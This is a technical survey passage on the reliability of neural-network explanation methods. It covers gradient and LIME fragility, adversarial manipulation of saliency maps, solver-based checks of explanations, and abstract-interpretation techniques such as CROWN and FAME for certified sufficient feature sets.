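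The errors are also unevenly distributed. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error. Many errors for the same prompt had the same sign, so exact measurements of a few components could be used to correct the estimates for the others. In tests on individual neurons in models with up to 32 billion parameters, this correction reduced the average error by 11% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time checking the largest estimates.

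For single neurons, the first-order estimates were sometimes very good to begin with. Zhang and colleagues tested layers of Gemma-2-9B with up to 14,336 neurons on a subject-verb agreement task. Exactly measuring the 32 neurons with the largest estimates was enough to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. On the factual task, reaching the same accuracy took 5,664 exact measurements per layer. Changing one neuron is usually a much smaller intervention than changing a whole attention head, so the Taylor bound gives reason to expect smaller errors. But even at this scale, a model that is almost linear for one task can be far from linear for another.

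## Experiments on the stability and correctness of explanations

If a network's gradient changes sharply over small distances, two images that look identical to a person can get very different gradient explanations, even when the network assigns both to the same class with nearly the same score. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) measures how much the explanations change.

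### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that the convolutional network SqueezeNet classifies correctly. They explained each prediction with the plain gradient, with integrated gradients and with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations on the image and on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. They then changed every pixel slightly, checked that the predicted class stayed the same and computed the explanations again. They divided each explanation map by its total to remove differences in overall magnitude, then compared the maps from before and after the change by the rank correlation over all pixels and by the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that stayed in the top 1,000.

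Random noise alone had a large effect. Randomly adding or subtracting 8 from each pixel value, on a 0–255 scale, reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change to below 30% for all three methods. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 image would overlap by about 2%, so the maps still had something in common. Noise also left their overall shape largely intact and mainly reshuffled importance within small areas, so someone who only looks at which part of a photograph is highlighted would notice less change than the overlap suggests.

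Deliberately chosen changes of the same size altered the explanations far more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for them in 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the maps. One version lowered the importance of the original top pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third moved importance into a region of their choice. In one example, SqueezeNet still classified a photograph as a trailer truck, but the explanation had moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to change, perhaps because they average the slope along a long line. Explanations on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, were more robust.

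Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the effect to curvature combined with a large number of pixels. A small change δ alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Their simplest case is S = g(w·x), a linear score passed through a curve g. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every entry of the gradient changes by the relative amount

ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) · g″(w·x)/g′(w·x).

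For a weight vector of fixed Euclidean length, the sum of absolute weights can grow like the square root of the number of pixels. Many invisible pixel changes can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

But this case can't explain the experiment's result, because the relative change is the same for every pixel. The ranking therefore stays the same, and dividing the map by its total removes the change. The gradient has to change direction as well as length to reorder the pixels, which can happen when the image crosses a boundary between two linear regions.

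Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the explanation methods aren't broken, because each map correctly gives the slope at its own input. The experiment shows that the slope at an image is a poor guide to the slopes at images very close to it. It doesn't show how far the network's output departs from a straight line over the same distance. A narrow ripple in the output can change the gradient's direction while hardly changing the output itself, and an average slope over the neighbourhood might still be informative.

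### Manipulating an explanation to match a target

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and made explanations match a target that they had picked in advance. They start with an image x and a target map hᵗ, such as the explanation of a different photograph. Then they use gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

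‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. The constant γ sets the balance between them.

A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero inside each linear region, so they give gradient descent no direction in which to change the image. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with the smooth approximation softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, during the search, then test the altered image on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues made the same substitution.

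They ran the search on 100 random ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, including the gradient and integrated gradients, using the VGG-16 network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and their explanations closely resembled the targets. For instance, a photograph of a dog received the explanation of a cat. Results were similar for three other networks and for CIFAR-10.

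A small change to the input can turn the gradient sharply without changing the output. In the two-feature network f = 0.5 + 0.2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 0.6), the output at (0.5, 0.599) is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.2, 0). At (0.51, 0.601) the output is still exactly 0.6, because the small gain from x1 cancels the small loss from x2. But x2 has crossed 0.6, where the second ReLU switches on, so the gradient is now (0.2, −2), 84 degrees from the first. A perturbation to an image can change many thousands of pixels and cross many more such boundaries, which gives an attacker far more ways to turn the gradient while holding the output constant.

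### Curvature and smoothing

Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface were flat near an image, moving along it couldn't turn the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues use this to bound how much an explanation can change. For a softplus network whose gradient doesn't get too close to zero, they prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ|·d(p, q) ≤ β·C·d(p, q).

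Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, and p and q are two nearby inputs with the same output. The distance d(p, q) is measured along the surface of equal output that contains them, λ is the surface's largest curvature in the area, and C depends on the weights. Even a moderate λ allows a large change in n when two images are close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the upper bound goes to infinity, which reflects the kinks in a ReLU network's surfaces of equal output.

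The experiments show that these surfaces bend sharply near ordinary photographs, but leave open how flat the decision boundary is.

One remedy based on the bound is to compute the explanation with a small β while the original network still makes the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 works well. As they lowered β, the explanations of manipulated images became similar to the original explanations again. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but this was much harder than manipulating the unsmoothed one. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

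The two remedies, replacing ReLU with softplus and averaging gradients over noisy inputs, are closely related. For a network with a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the softplus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient over noisy inputs. The noise distribution is close to normal and widens as the softplus parameter β shrinks. For deeper networks, they only observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

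A smoothed explanation describes a wider neighbourhood than the original gradient. With β = 10 in both units of the two-feature network, the gradients at (0.5, 0.599) and (0.51, 0.601) both become about (0.2, −1). At (0.5, 0.5), the smoothed gradient is about (0.2, −0.54), although the network's actual slope for x2 there is zero. The smoothed gradient therefore ranks x2 as more important than x1, which is more useful than the original ranking for large changes but wrong for changes of up to 0.1.

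Whoever trains a model can manipulate its explanations without changing the input. Real data lie on a thin surface in the space of possible inputs, and the model's outputs on that surface don't determine its slopes perpendicular to it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues from this that retraining a model can change its explanations arbitrarily.

### Kernel width near a class boundary

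LIME averages over a neighbourhood, so its results depend on the neighbourhood's width. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Locally Invariant Explanations* with a function of two features, x and y, where only x determines the class and class 1 occupies a strip between two areas of class 0. They ran LIME with kernel widths of 1 and 2 at one point well inside class 0 and at two points near the edge of the strip. The two widths gave similar weights at the interior point, but considerably different weights on x near the edge.

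The difference arises because a narrow kernel near one edge of the strip mostly covers inputs where the probability of class 1 rises with x. A wide kernel also reaches the other edge, where the probability falls again, so the two slopes partly cancel. In the two-feature network, widening the neighbourhood changed which feature ranked first. LIME depends most on its settings near the boundary, and people often want an explanation because a case is close to it.

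Widening the kernel doesn't solve the problem. In tests on five datasets, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that wider kernels generally made explanations more consistent between similar inputs, or left consistency about the same. But the surrogate's error often rose as the kernel widened, before levelling off.

Their own method, LINEX, draws two random resamples of the neighbourhood and fits them jointly, with a limit on the size of each fit's weights. They prove that, under certain assumptions, LINEX gives a feature a weight of zero if separate fits to the two resamples would give it weights of opposite signs, and the smaller of the two weights if the signs match. For a random forest on the Iris flower data, LINEX cut the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers from 0.319 to 0.044. The surrogate's error at the explained input was about the same as LIME's (0.013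 against 0.015).

LINEX can miss features that matter because it drops those with unstable effects. Dhurandhar and colleagues examined six images of clothing that appeared to lie close to a class boundary. When they erased the 15% of pixels that LINEX ranked highest, the network's predicted class didn't meaningfully change. When they erased the pixels ranked highest by MeLIME, a LIME variant that samples more realistic images, the class changed for all six, for example from "sneaker" to "sandal". They describe such cases as rare, and LINEX did better than MeLIME in their wider test. Still, LINEX's approach is likely to work poorly where a small change can flip the decision.

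### Curved surrogates

If the network is nonlinear within LIME's neighbourhood, a nonlinear surrogate should fit it better than a linear one. Shi and colleagues used support vector regression as the surrogate, which ignores errors below a set tolerance, and their image results suggested a large gain. They also tested it on 1,000 Chinese texts using the sentiment classifier SnowNLP. For text they chose a Gaussian kernel, which builds the surrogate from bell-shaped functions centred on the samples. This surrogate had a higher R² than LIME for 98.4% of the texts and a smaller error at the explained text for 95%. As with the images, they changed both the sampling and the surrogate, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the surrogate alone.

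Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ran a cleaner comparison on tabular data. They fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples, converted it into a neural decision tree, which replaces hard yes/no splits with gradual transitions, and then adjusted it by gradient descent. The model being explained was always a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² on samples around each explained input. It also includes GLIME, a LIME variant that keeps the linear surrogate but builds the closeness weighting into the sampling, so it draws more samples near the input.

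| Dataset | Linear LIME | GLIME (linear) | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.713 |

The average R² over the eight datasets is 0.51 for linear LIME and 0.75 for the neural decision tree. The gain is largest for California Housing and very small for Diabetes, where the linear surrogate already fits well. The linear surrogate fits better than the tree for Ames Housing. All eight networks have the same hidden layers, so depth alone doesn't determine how well a linear surrogate fits.

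Bouyahia and Kalogeratos nevertheless conclude that linear models fundamentally cannot approximate deep networks locally. In a separate test with networks of increasing depth, they report that the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 at three or more hidden layers. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where R² for four-layer networks is never below 0.24 and is above 0.86 in two cases.

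GLIME's results also suggest that curvature in the surrogate isn't always what improves the fit. GLIME's surrogate is linear, yet it beats the neural decision tree on two datasets, and on two others, Digits and Covertype, it achieves about four fifths of the tree's improvement over linear LIME. A linear function usually fits better over a smaller region, so changing the sampling can raise R² without changing the surrogate's form. On California Housing, however, GLIME achieves only a quarter of the tree's improvement, so the curved surrogate seems to capture something there that a linear one can't.

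The neural decision tree, the more flexible surrogate, was also less stable than linear LIME. On Digits, the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.816 for the tree and 0.980 for linear LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation may help find a more faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method once cannot tell whether it has.

### What a fidelity score leaves unchecked

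R² depends on the average squared error, so a high value can hide large errors on a few samples. A surrogate with an R² of 0.96, the best value in the table, could be exact on 99% of the samples and off by two standard deviations of the network's output on the other 1%. If the class changes only in that 1%, the surrogate can miss the change. A flexible surrogate can also reach a higher R² by memorising the samples it was fitted to, unless R² is computed on new samples. Shi and colleagues don't describe a separate test set.

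A surrogate that matches the network at the explained input may be far off at other real inputs. Dhurandhar and colleagues measured this for a neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. MeLIME's surrogates differed from the network's output by only 0.001 on average at the images they explained, but by 0.277 on neighbouring test images. Those neighbours are different garments, so this is a much larger change than a small perturbation. LINEX had a much larger error at the explained image, 0.100, but its error on neighbouring images was 0.304, close to MeLIME's.

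A good fit to the outputs also doesn't guarantee correct weights. Shi and colleagues switch related words on and off together so that their samples respect the structure of the language. If two words always appear and disappear together, no sample can separate their effects, so a surrogate could put all the weight on either word and have the same R².

With a curved surrogate, the fidelity score may not apply to the explanation that the user sees. A Gaussian-kernel surrogate has coefficients for samples rather than features, so ranking the features takes another step. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the explanation as the gradient of the neural decision tree at the input, although one can also read rules off the tree. The R² of 0.96 is for the whole curved function. The function's gradient at one point again gives a linear approximation, which may fit the samples much less well.

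### Checking explanations with a solver

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked explanations against every possible input rather than a sample, which can miss exceptions. They tested boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, because a solver could handle their logical encoding of these models far more efficiently than an earlier encoding of neural networks.

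The encoding turns each path through each tree into a rule of the form "if these features have these values, this tree adds this score". Other constraints add up the scores for each class. The solver searches for an input that has all the feature values named in the explanation but gets a different class. If it finds one, the explanation is too optimistic, meaning it isn't sufficient. A sufficient explanation can still be too pessimistic, meaning it isn't minimal.

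A small model of animal classes shows how an explanation can fail. The model correctly classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor, a tool that explains predictions with if-then rules, produces a rule with four conditions: the animal has no hair, produces no milk, has no fins and, according to the dataset, has no teeth. But a toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. A sufficient explanation for the pit viper needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

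Anchor outputs a list of feature values, which the solver can check directly. LIME outputs feature weights, so one first has to choose which features to hold fixed, for example those with the largest weights in favour of the predicted class, and the result of the check depends partly on that choice.

On two of the five datasets, Anchor's explanations were too optimistic for more than 99% of instances, and on two others for more than 80%. LIME's explanations were often more pessimistic than Anchor's, but neither tool consistently produced fewer optimistic explanations.

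These percentages count explanations with at least one exception anywhere in the input space, however rare, so a rule that holds for 99.9% of the matching inputs still counts as a failure. Some exceptions may be combinations of features that never occur in reality, although one of them, the toad, is a real animal.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues propose counting the exceptions to find out how common they are, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. A model counter determines how many inputs satisfy a set of logical constraints, while a solver only determines whether there is one. In the two-feature network, for example, {x1} isn't sufficient at (0.5, 0.5). With x1 held at 0.5, the class changes only when x2 exceeds 0.9, so {x1} fails for 10% of the matching inputs, measured here by length instead of a count.

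LIME's weights estimate how much the output changes on average when features change, and Anchor only aims for rules that hold with high probability on sampled inputs. It is therefore fair to object that LIME was never meant to find sufficient features, and a simple example shows how much this matters. A model has three features that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs "yes" if the score 3a + 2b + 2c is above 3.5. For the input (1, 1, 1), a linear surrogate can reproduce the score perfectly, and it ranks a first. But a alone isn't sufficient, since it contributes only 3, while b and c together contribute 4 and form a minimal sufficient explanation that leaves out a.

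An explanation can fail the solver's test even when the model's score is perfectly linear and the weights are exactly right. The failure rates that Ignatiev and colleagues report are therefore not evidence about local linearity. They also come from boosted trees, so we can't use them to estimate how often explanations of neural networks would fail. They do show that a common way of reading explanations is unsafe. A doctor or loan officer who sees a short list of important features may assume that the decision would stay the same as long as those features do. On four of the five datasets, most of Anchor's explanations had at least one counterexample, a possible input with the same values for the listed features but a different decision.

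## How abstract interpretation produces an explanation with a proof

A program can't prove that a set of features is sufficient by trying inputs one at a time, because a perturbation set over continuous features contains infinitely many inputs. Abstract interpretation computes with a description of the whole perturbation set and derives a range that contains every output the network could produce for those inputs.

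### From program analysis to neural networks

Computer scientists developed abstract interpretation to check ordinary software. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, presented it as a unified approach to program analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. Suppose a program divides by a variable n, and we want to know whether n can be zero. An analyser can track a range that must contain n after each step, instead of running the program on every possible input. If the range at the division is [1, 100], no input can cause a division by zero. If it is [−3, 100], the analyser raises an alarm. The alarm may be false, because the range can include values that n never takes.

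An analysis is sound if its ranges never miss a value that can occur. A sound analysis certifies only true properties, but it may not certify all of them. *Abstract Interpretation*, a later overview of the field, explains that no analyser can certify every true property of every program, because the problem is undecidable. Engineers have nevertheless built industrial tools that raise few or no false alarms for particular kinds of program.

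Feed-forward neural networks are easier to analyse in one respect, because they have a fixed number of steps and no loops. A solver can therefore in principle decide exactly whether a ReLU network keeps its prediction throughout a box of inputs. But Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that this problem is NP-complete. Exact solvers quickly become too slow as networks grow, so neural network analysers allow false alarms to save time.

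In 2018, Gehr and colleagues applied abstract interpretation to convolutional networks with an analyser called AI2. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) reports that AI2 can automatically prove that a network is robust, meaning that no input in a stated set changes the predicted class.

Every such analyser needs an abstract domain, which is the family of descriptions it may use for sets of values. The simplest domain consists of intervals, one for each number in the computation. The analyser also needs a version of each operation that works on descriptions. In the notation of Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, γ(a) is the set of values that a description a stands for. An abstract operation f^A is a sound version of an operation f if

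{ f(x) : x in γ(a) } ⊆ γ(f^A(a)).

The set on the right may be larger than the set on the left, but it must contain it.

### Passing intervals through a network

Suppose each input xᵢ to a hidden unit lies in an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ]. The unit's weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b is lowest when xᵢ equals lᵢ for every positive weight and uᵢ for every negative weight, and highest when these choices are swapped. The ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

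As an example, the network f = 0.5 + 0.2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 0.6) has two features and predicts "yes" if f is above 0. The input is (0.5, 0.5), and the perturbation set is the unit square. The table shows the intervals when only x1 is free and when both features are free.

| Quantity | x1 free, x2 held at 0.5 | Both free |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x2 − 0.6 | −0.1 | [−0.6, 0.4] |
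| ReLU(x2 − 0.6) | 0 | [0, 0.4] |
| f | [0.5, 0.7] | [−0.3, 0.7] |

With x2 held fixed, f is at least 0.5 for every allowed x1, which proves that the class is always "yes". With both features free, the interval includes negative numbers, so the analysis can't certify the class. The class can in fact change, since f is −0.3 at (0, 1), but the interval alone doesn't prove that.

The result is sound because each step is sound. If the true values entering a layer lie in their intervals, the rules above guarantee that the true values leaving it do too. The inputs lie in their intervals by definition, so the true values at every later layer, including the output, also lie in theirs.

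The method works the same way with several classes. Bassan and colleagues give an example of a small network with three inputs that scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46 for the input (0, 1, 1). They let the first feature vary over [0, 1] and hold the other two fixed. The first hidden unit computes 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, so its interval is [3, 5]. Propagating the intervals through to the output gives [15, 22] for class 1 and [46, 55] for class 2. The second and third features are sufficient because the lower bound for class 2 exceeds the upper bound for class 1.

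### How intervals lose precision

Suppose a network has two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x), and its output is 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is always 0.1. But if x can be anywhere in [0, 1], both units have the interval [0, 1], and the output's interval is

0.1 + [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−0.9, 1.1].

The lower end would require x to be 0 for one unit and 1 for the other. An interval records the values a unit can take but not how they depend on the input, so the analysis can't exclude this combination. Pal and colleagues give two simpler cases of this dependency problem. If x lies in [−c, c], interval analysis gives [−2c, 2c] for x − x, which is always 0, and [−c², c²] for x·x, which is never negative.

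The problem does not arise in the two-feature network because each feature enters only one unit, so [−0.3, 0.7] is its exact output range. In an ordinary network, every unit in a layer may depend on all the features, and the excess width grows from layer to layer. As a result, a deep network's output intervals are often too wide to certify anything.

The same loss can occur when comparing the scores of two classes. If the score for "yes" is 0.1 + ReLU(x) and the score for "no" is ReLU(x), their intervals for x in [0, 1] are [0.1, 1.1] and [0, 1]. These intervals overlap, although the score for "yes" is higher by 0.1 at every input. Bounding the difference between the scores is therefore better, if the domain can represent what they have in common.

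AI2 uses zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of noise variables that range over [−1, 1]. Several values can use the same variable, so a zonotope can represent dependence between them. In an example that Zhang and Wiklicky take from the AI2 paper, two values are 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃. The next layer doubles the first value and subtracts the second, which gives 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, a number between −2 and 2. Intervals would give [−3, 3], because they don't record that both values contain ε₁.

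### Linear bounds

Later analysers, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, give each unit a lower and an upper bound that hold across the perturbation set. Both bounds are linear functions of the input features, so contributions from the same feature can cancel.

A weighted sum is already linear, so only the ReLU requires an approximation. Let z lie in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. In both cases the two bounds coincide and nothing is lost. If l is negative and u is positive, then

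α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the straight line through the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. It is valid because the ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this line within the interval.

For a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit with its upper line where a larger value would raise the quantity CROWN is bounding from above, and with its lower line where a larger value would reduce it. The result is a single linear function of the input features, whose largest value over a box is easy to find.

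On [0, 1], both units in the example above are always on, so the linear bounds give the exact output, 0.1 + x − x = 0.1. On [−1, 1], the units may be on or off, and the bounds are no longer exact, although the true output is still 0.1 everywhere. The upper line is (x + 1)/2. With α = 1/2, the output's range is [−0.4, 0.6]. With α = 0 or α = 1, it is [−0.9, 1.1], no better than intervals. Splitting [−1, 1] at 0 and analysing the halves separately removes the error, because both units have a fixed state in each half. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units, which can be in the thousands.

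In the two-feature network, the sum x2 − 0.6 ranges over [−0.6, 0.4], so ReLU(x2 − 0.6) is at most 0.4·x2. If we choose α = 0 for the lower line, the network satisfies

0.5 + 0.2·x1 − 0.8·x2 ≤ f ≤ 0.5 + 0.2·x1

on the whole square. The upper bound happens to be the first-order Taylor expansion at (0.5, 0.5), the function that a gradient explanation describes. The lower bound proves that the network can't fall more than 0.8 below it, and at x2 = 1 it does fall by exactly that much. A gradient or a LIME surrogate is a single linear function with an unknown error over the region, whereas linear bounds limit the error at every point. They remain valid where the network is strongly non-linear, but the gap between them may then be too wide to be useful.

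### Freeing one feature at a time

A simple deletion algorithm finds explanations by using a verifier, a program that can certify a prediction over a set of inputs. The verifier proves a property for all inputs in the set, finds a counterexample or stops without an answer. Bassan and colleagues describe the algorithm, and other papers use similar versions.

1. Hold every feature at its original value.
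2. Pick a held feature and ask the verifier for a proof that the class stays the same if this feature varies together with those already free.
3. If the verifier finds a proof, leave the feature free. Otherwise, keep it fixed.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still held form the explanation.

In the two-feature network with the unit square, interval analysis certifies that x1 can be free, because f then lies in [0.5, 0.7]. Freeing x2 as well gives [−0.3, 0.7], which doesn't certify "yes", so the algorithm keeps x2 fixed and returns {x2}, the feature with zero gradient, as the explanation.

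The algorithm frees a feature only when the verifier proves that the class cannot change, so its answer is sufficient with any sound verifier. If the verifier is exact, the answer is also minimal after a single pass. When freeing a feature would allow an input with a different class, freeing it later along with more features would still allow that input, so the feature must stay fixed and need not be tried again.

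The method requires one proof per feature, which makes it slow for images. If each pixel is one feature, a digit image with 784 pixels requires 784 proofs, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels requires 50,176. An exact solver may take a long time on each proof.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by analysing a smaller network. They merge units that behave similarly over the set of inputs, such as units with S-shaped activation functions whose outputs are all close to 1, and add an error interval that covers the difference. The small network then outputs a range that contains the original network's output, so a set of features that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails on the small network, the features may still be sufficient for the original, because the error intervals may have caused the failure. The procedure then moves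 to a somewhat larger network with smaller errors, tries to free more features, and repeats this until it reaches the original. A user who stops at an earlier stage still has a sufficient explanation, but it may contain features that a later stage would have freed.

### Why separate proofs do not combine

It is unsound to test every feature separately and in parallel and then free all those for which a proof exists, although this would be much faster. Suppose each feature in the two-feature network can move by up to 0.38 from (0.5, 0.5).

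| Free features | Lowest possible f | Class |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.524 | always "yes" |
| x2 | 0.04 | always "yes" |
| x1 and x2 | −0.036 | can become "no" |

Either feature can be free on its own, but not both together, because lowering x1 by 0.38 reduces the margin by 0.076, and only 0.04 remains after the worst change to x2. Each proof assumes that the other feature stays fixed, so the two proofs together prove nothing about inputs where both have changed.

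The explanation therefore depends on the order in which the deletion algorithm tries to remove features. If it tries x1 first, it returns {x2}, and if it tries x2 first, it returns {x1}. Both are minimal explanations of the same prediction. On larger networks, the order also affects the size of the explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a circular problem, since choosing a good order would require knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation should reveal.

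Fixing several features at once is sound, however. Suppose some features are already free and freeing feature i as well allows a different class. That class remains possible if more features are freed, so i has to stay fixed. If freeing feature j instead of i also allows a different class, then j has to stay fixed too, and the two results can't conflict.

### FAME's batch certificate

Linear bounds show how close each proof came to failing, which a verifier that returns only "proved" or "not proved" does not. Boumazouza and colleagues use this information to free many features with a single proof, in a method called FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations).

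For every rival class i, CROWN computes a linear function that is never below the rival's score minus the predicted class's score on the whole perturbation set. If this function is negative everywhere that the free features can reach, class i can't win. Its highest value consists of two parts:

- b̄ᵢ is the value of the linear function at the original input.
- cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can add to this value by moving within its allowed range.

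In a linear function, the effects of different features simply add up. The worst case for a set A of free features is therefore the sum of their separate worst cases, and the batch certificate is

Φ(A) = max over rival classes i of [ b̄ᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ], summed over the features j in A.

If Φ(A) is negative, every feature in A can be free at the same time.

In the two-feature example, "yes" has the score f and "no" can have the constant score 0, so the difference to bound is −f. From the lower bound on f over the unit square,

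−f ≤ −0.5 − 0.2·x1 + 0.8·x2.

The right-hand side is −0.2 at (0.5, 0.5). Moving x1 down to 0 can add 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1, so freeing x1 brings the total to −0.1, which is still negative. Moving x2 up to 1 can add 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, so freeing x2 would bring the total to 0.2 on its own, or 0.3 together with x1. FAME therefore frees only x1 and returns {x2}, the same explanation as the deletion algorithm.

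The certificate also applies to the set in which each feature can move by up to 0.38. The bound for this set is −0.32 at the input, and x1 can raise it by up to 0.076 and x2 by up to 0.28. Either increase alone is within the margin of 0.32, but their sum, 0.356, exceeds it.

Choosing the largest possible A is a knapsack problem, because each feature uses up some of the margin and the total must not exceed it. With two classes, the best solution is to add features in order of how much margin they use, smallest first, until the margin runs out. With more classes, each feature uses a different amount of each rival's margin, and the chosen features must stay within all the margins at once, which makes the problem NP-hard. FAME then chooses greedily. It compares features by the largest share each would use of any rival's margin, and repeatedly picks the one with the smallest such share. One backward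 pass through the bounds gives the amounts for every feature, so the method doesn't need a new proof for each one.

The certificate can fail even when a proof exists, because the linear bound must hold over the whole perturbation set and may be loose at the input. For example, changing the weight −2 in the two-feature network to −4 makes the bound −0.5 − 0.2·x1 + 1.6·x2. At the input (0.5, 0.5), this bound is +0.2, although −f is −0.6. The bound leaves no margin even at the input, so the certificate can't free any feature. But x1 is still safe to free, because the second ReLU stays off while x2 is fixed.

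FAME deals with loose bounds in two ways. The first is to compute them on a smaller set of inputs, in which at most m features differ from the original. Suppose a unit adds up 100 pixels with weights of 1, and each pixel can change by up to 0.05. The unit's sum can change by up to 5, but only by 0.5 if no more than ten pixels change. A narrower range leaves fewer ReLUs undecided and tightens the bounds on the rest. The certificate on this set can free up to m features. FAME tries different values of m and keeps the largest batch of freed features it finds. It then recomputes the bounds with those features free and up to m others changing, and repeats the process until it can free no more.

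FAME's other remedy is to test the remaining features one by one at the end, computing new bounds each time. In the network with the weight −4, holding x2 at 0.5 gives −f = −0.5 − 0.2·x1, which is never above −0.5, so the test frees x1 after all.

The final stage restarts its scan after every success because linear bounds can get tighter when freeing a feature enlarges the set, even though a larger set should make proofs harder. A common rule sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u is at least −l, and to 0 otherwise. For −ReLU(x), this rule gives an upper bound of 0.8 on [−0.8, 0.9] but 0 on the larger interval [−1, 0.9].

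Boumazouza and colleagues can then look for features that FAME kept unnecessarily. They first search for an adversarial input that changes the class by altering only the free features and one held feature. If they find one, the held feature has to stay. They check the remaining held features with VERIX+, an existing explanation method that relies on an exact solver. On most of the image classifiers they tested, FAME produced smaller explanations in less time than VERIX+ alone.

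### When the largest weight isn't decisive

A feature's cost in the batch certificate depends on both its weight and how far it can move in the harmful direction. This matters even for a perfectly linear model. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, consider a classifier with two features between 0 and 1 and the score

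d = −0.8·x1 + 2·x2 + 0.05.

The model predicts the positive class if its score d is above 0. The weight of x2 is 2.5 times as large in magnitude as the weight of x1, so a gradient explanation ranks x2 first for every input. At the input (0.0526, 0.3), the score is about 0.608. If we hold x1 at 0.0526, the score is at least 0.008 for every allowed x2, so {x1} is sufficient for the prediction even though x1 has the smaller weight. If we instead hold x2 at 0.3 and raise x1 to 1, the score falls to −0.15 and the class changes, so {x2} is not sufficient.

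This is because x2 is already near its minimum and x1 is far from its maximum. Lowering x2 from 0.3 to 0 reduces the margin of 0.608 by 0.6, which is not enough to change the classification. Raising x1 from 0.0526 to 1 reduces the margin by 0.758, which is enough. FAME's certificate would give the same answer, because the linear bound is exact for a linear model.

As with the three-feature score 3a + 2b + 2c, the weights are exactly right, but their ranking may not agree with a sufficient explanation, even when the model is perfectly linear.

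### Abstract feature importance for support vector machines

Pal and colleagues use abstract interpretation to produce importance scores instead of a set of features. They object that LIME assumes a locally linear decision boundary without a guarantee that the model has one. Their method explains support vector machines (SVMs), which classify an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to certain training examples. A function called a kernel, which may be non-linear, computes these similarities.

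They describe the set of inputs with one noise variable per feature and pass it through the SVM. The score comes out in the form

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + a_nε_n + a_rε_r.

Each εᵢ ranges over [−1, 1] and tracks feature i, while ε_r collects all the errors from approximating non-linear operations. The abstract feature importance of feature i is |aᵢ|. Computing it requires no dataset or sampling. It can describe the whole input space or the neighbourhood of one prediction, depending on the initial set of inputs.

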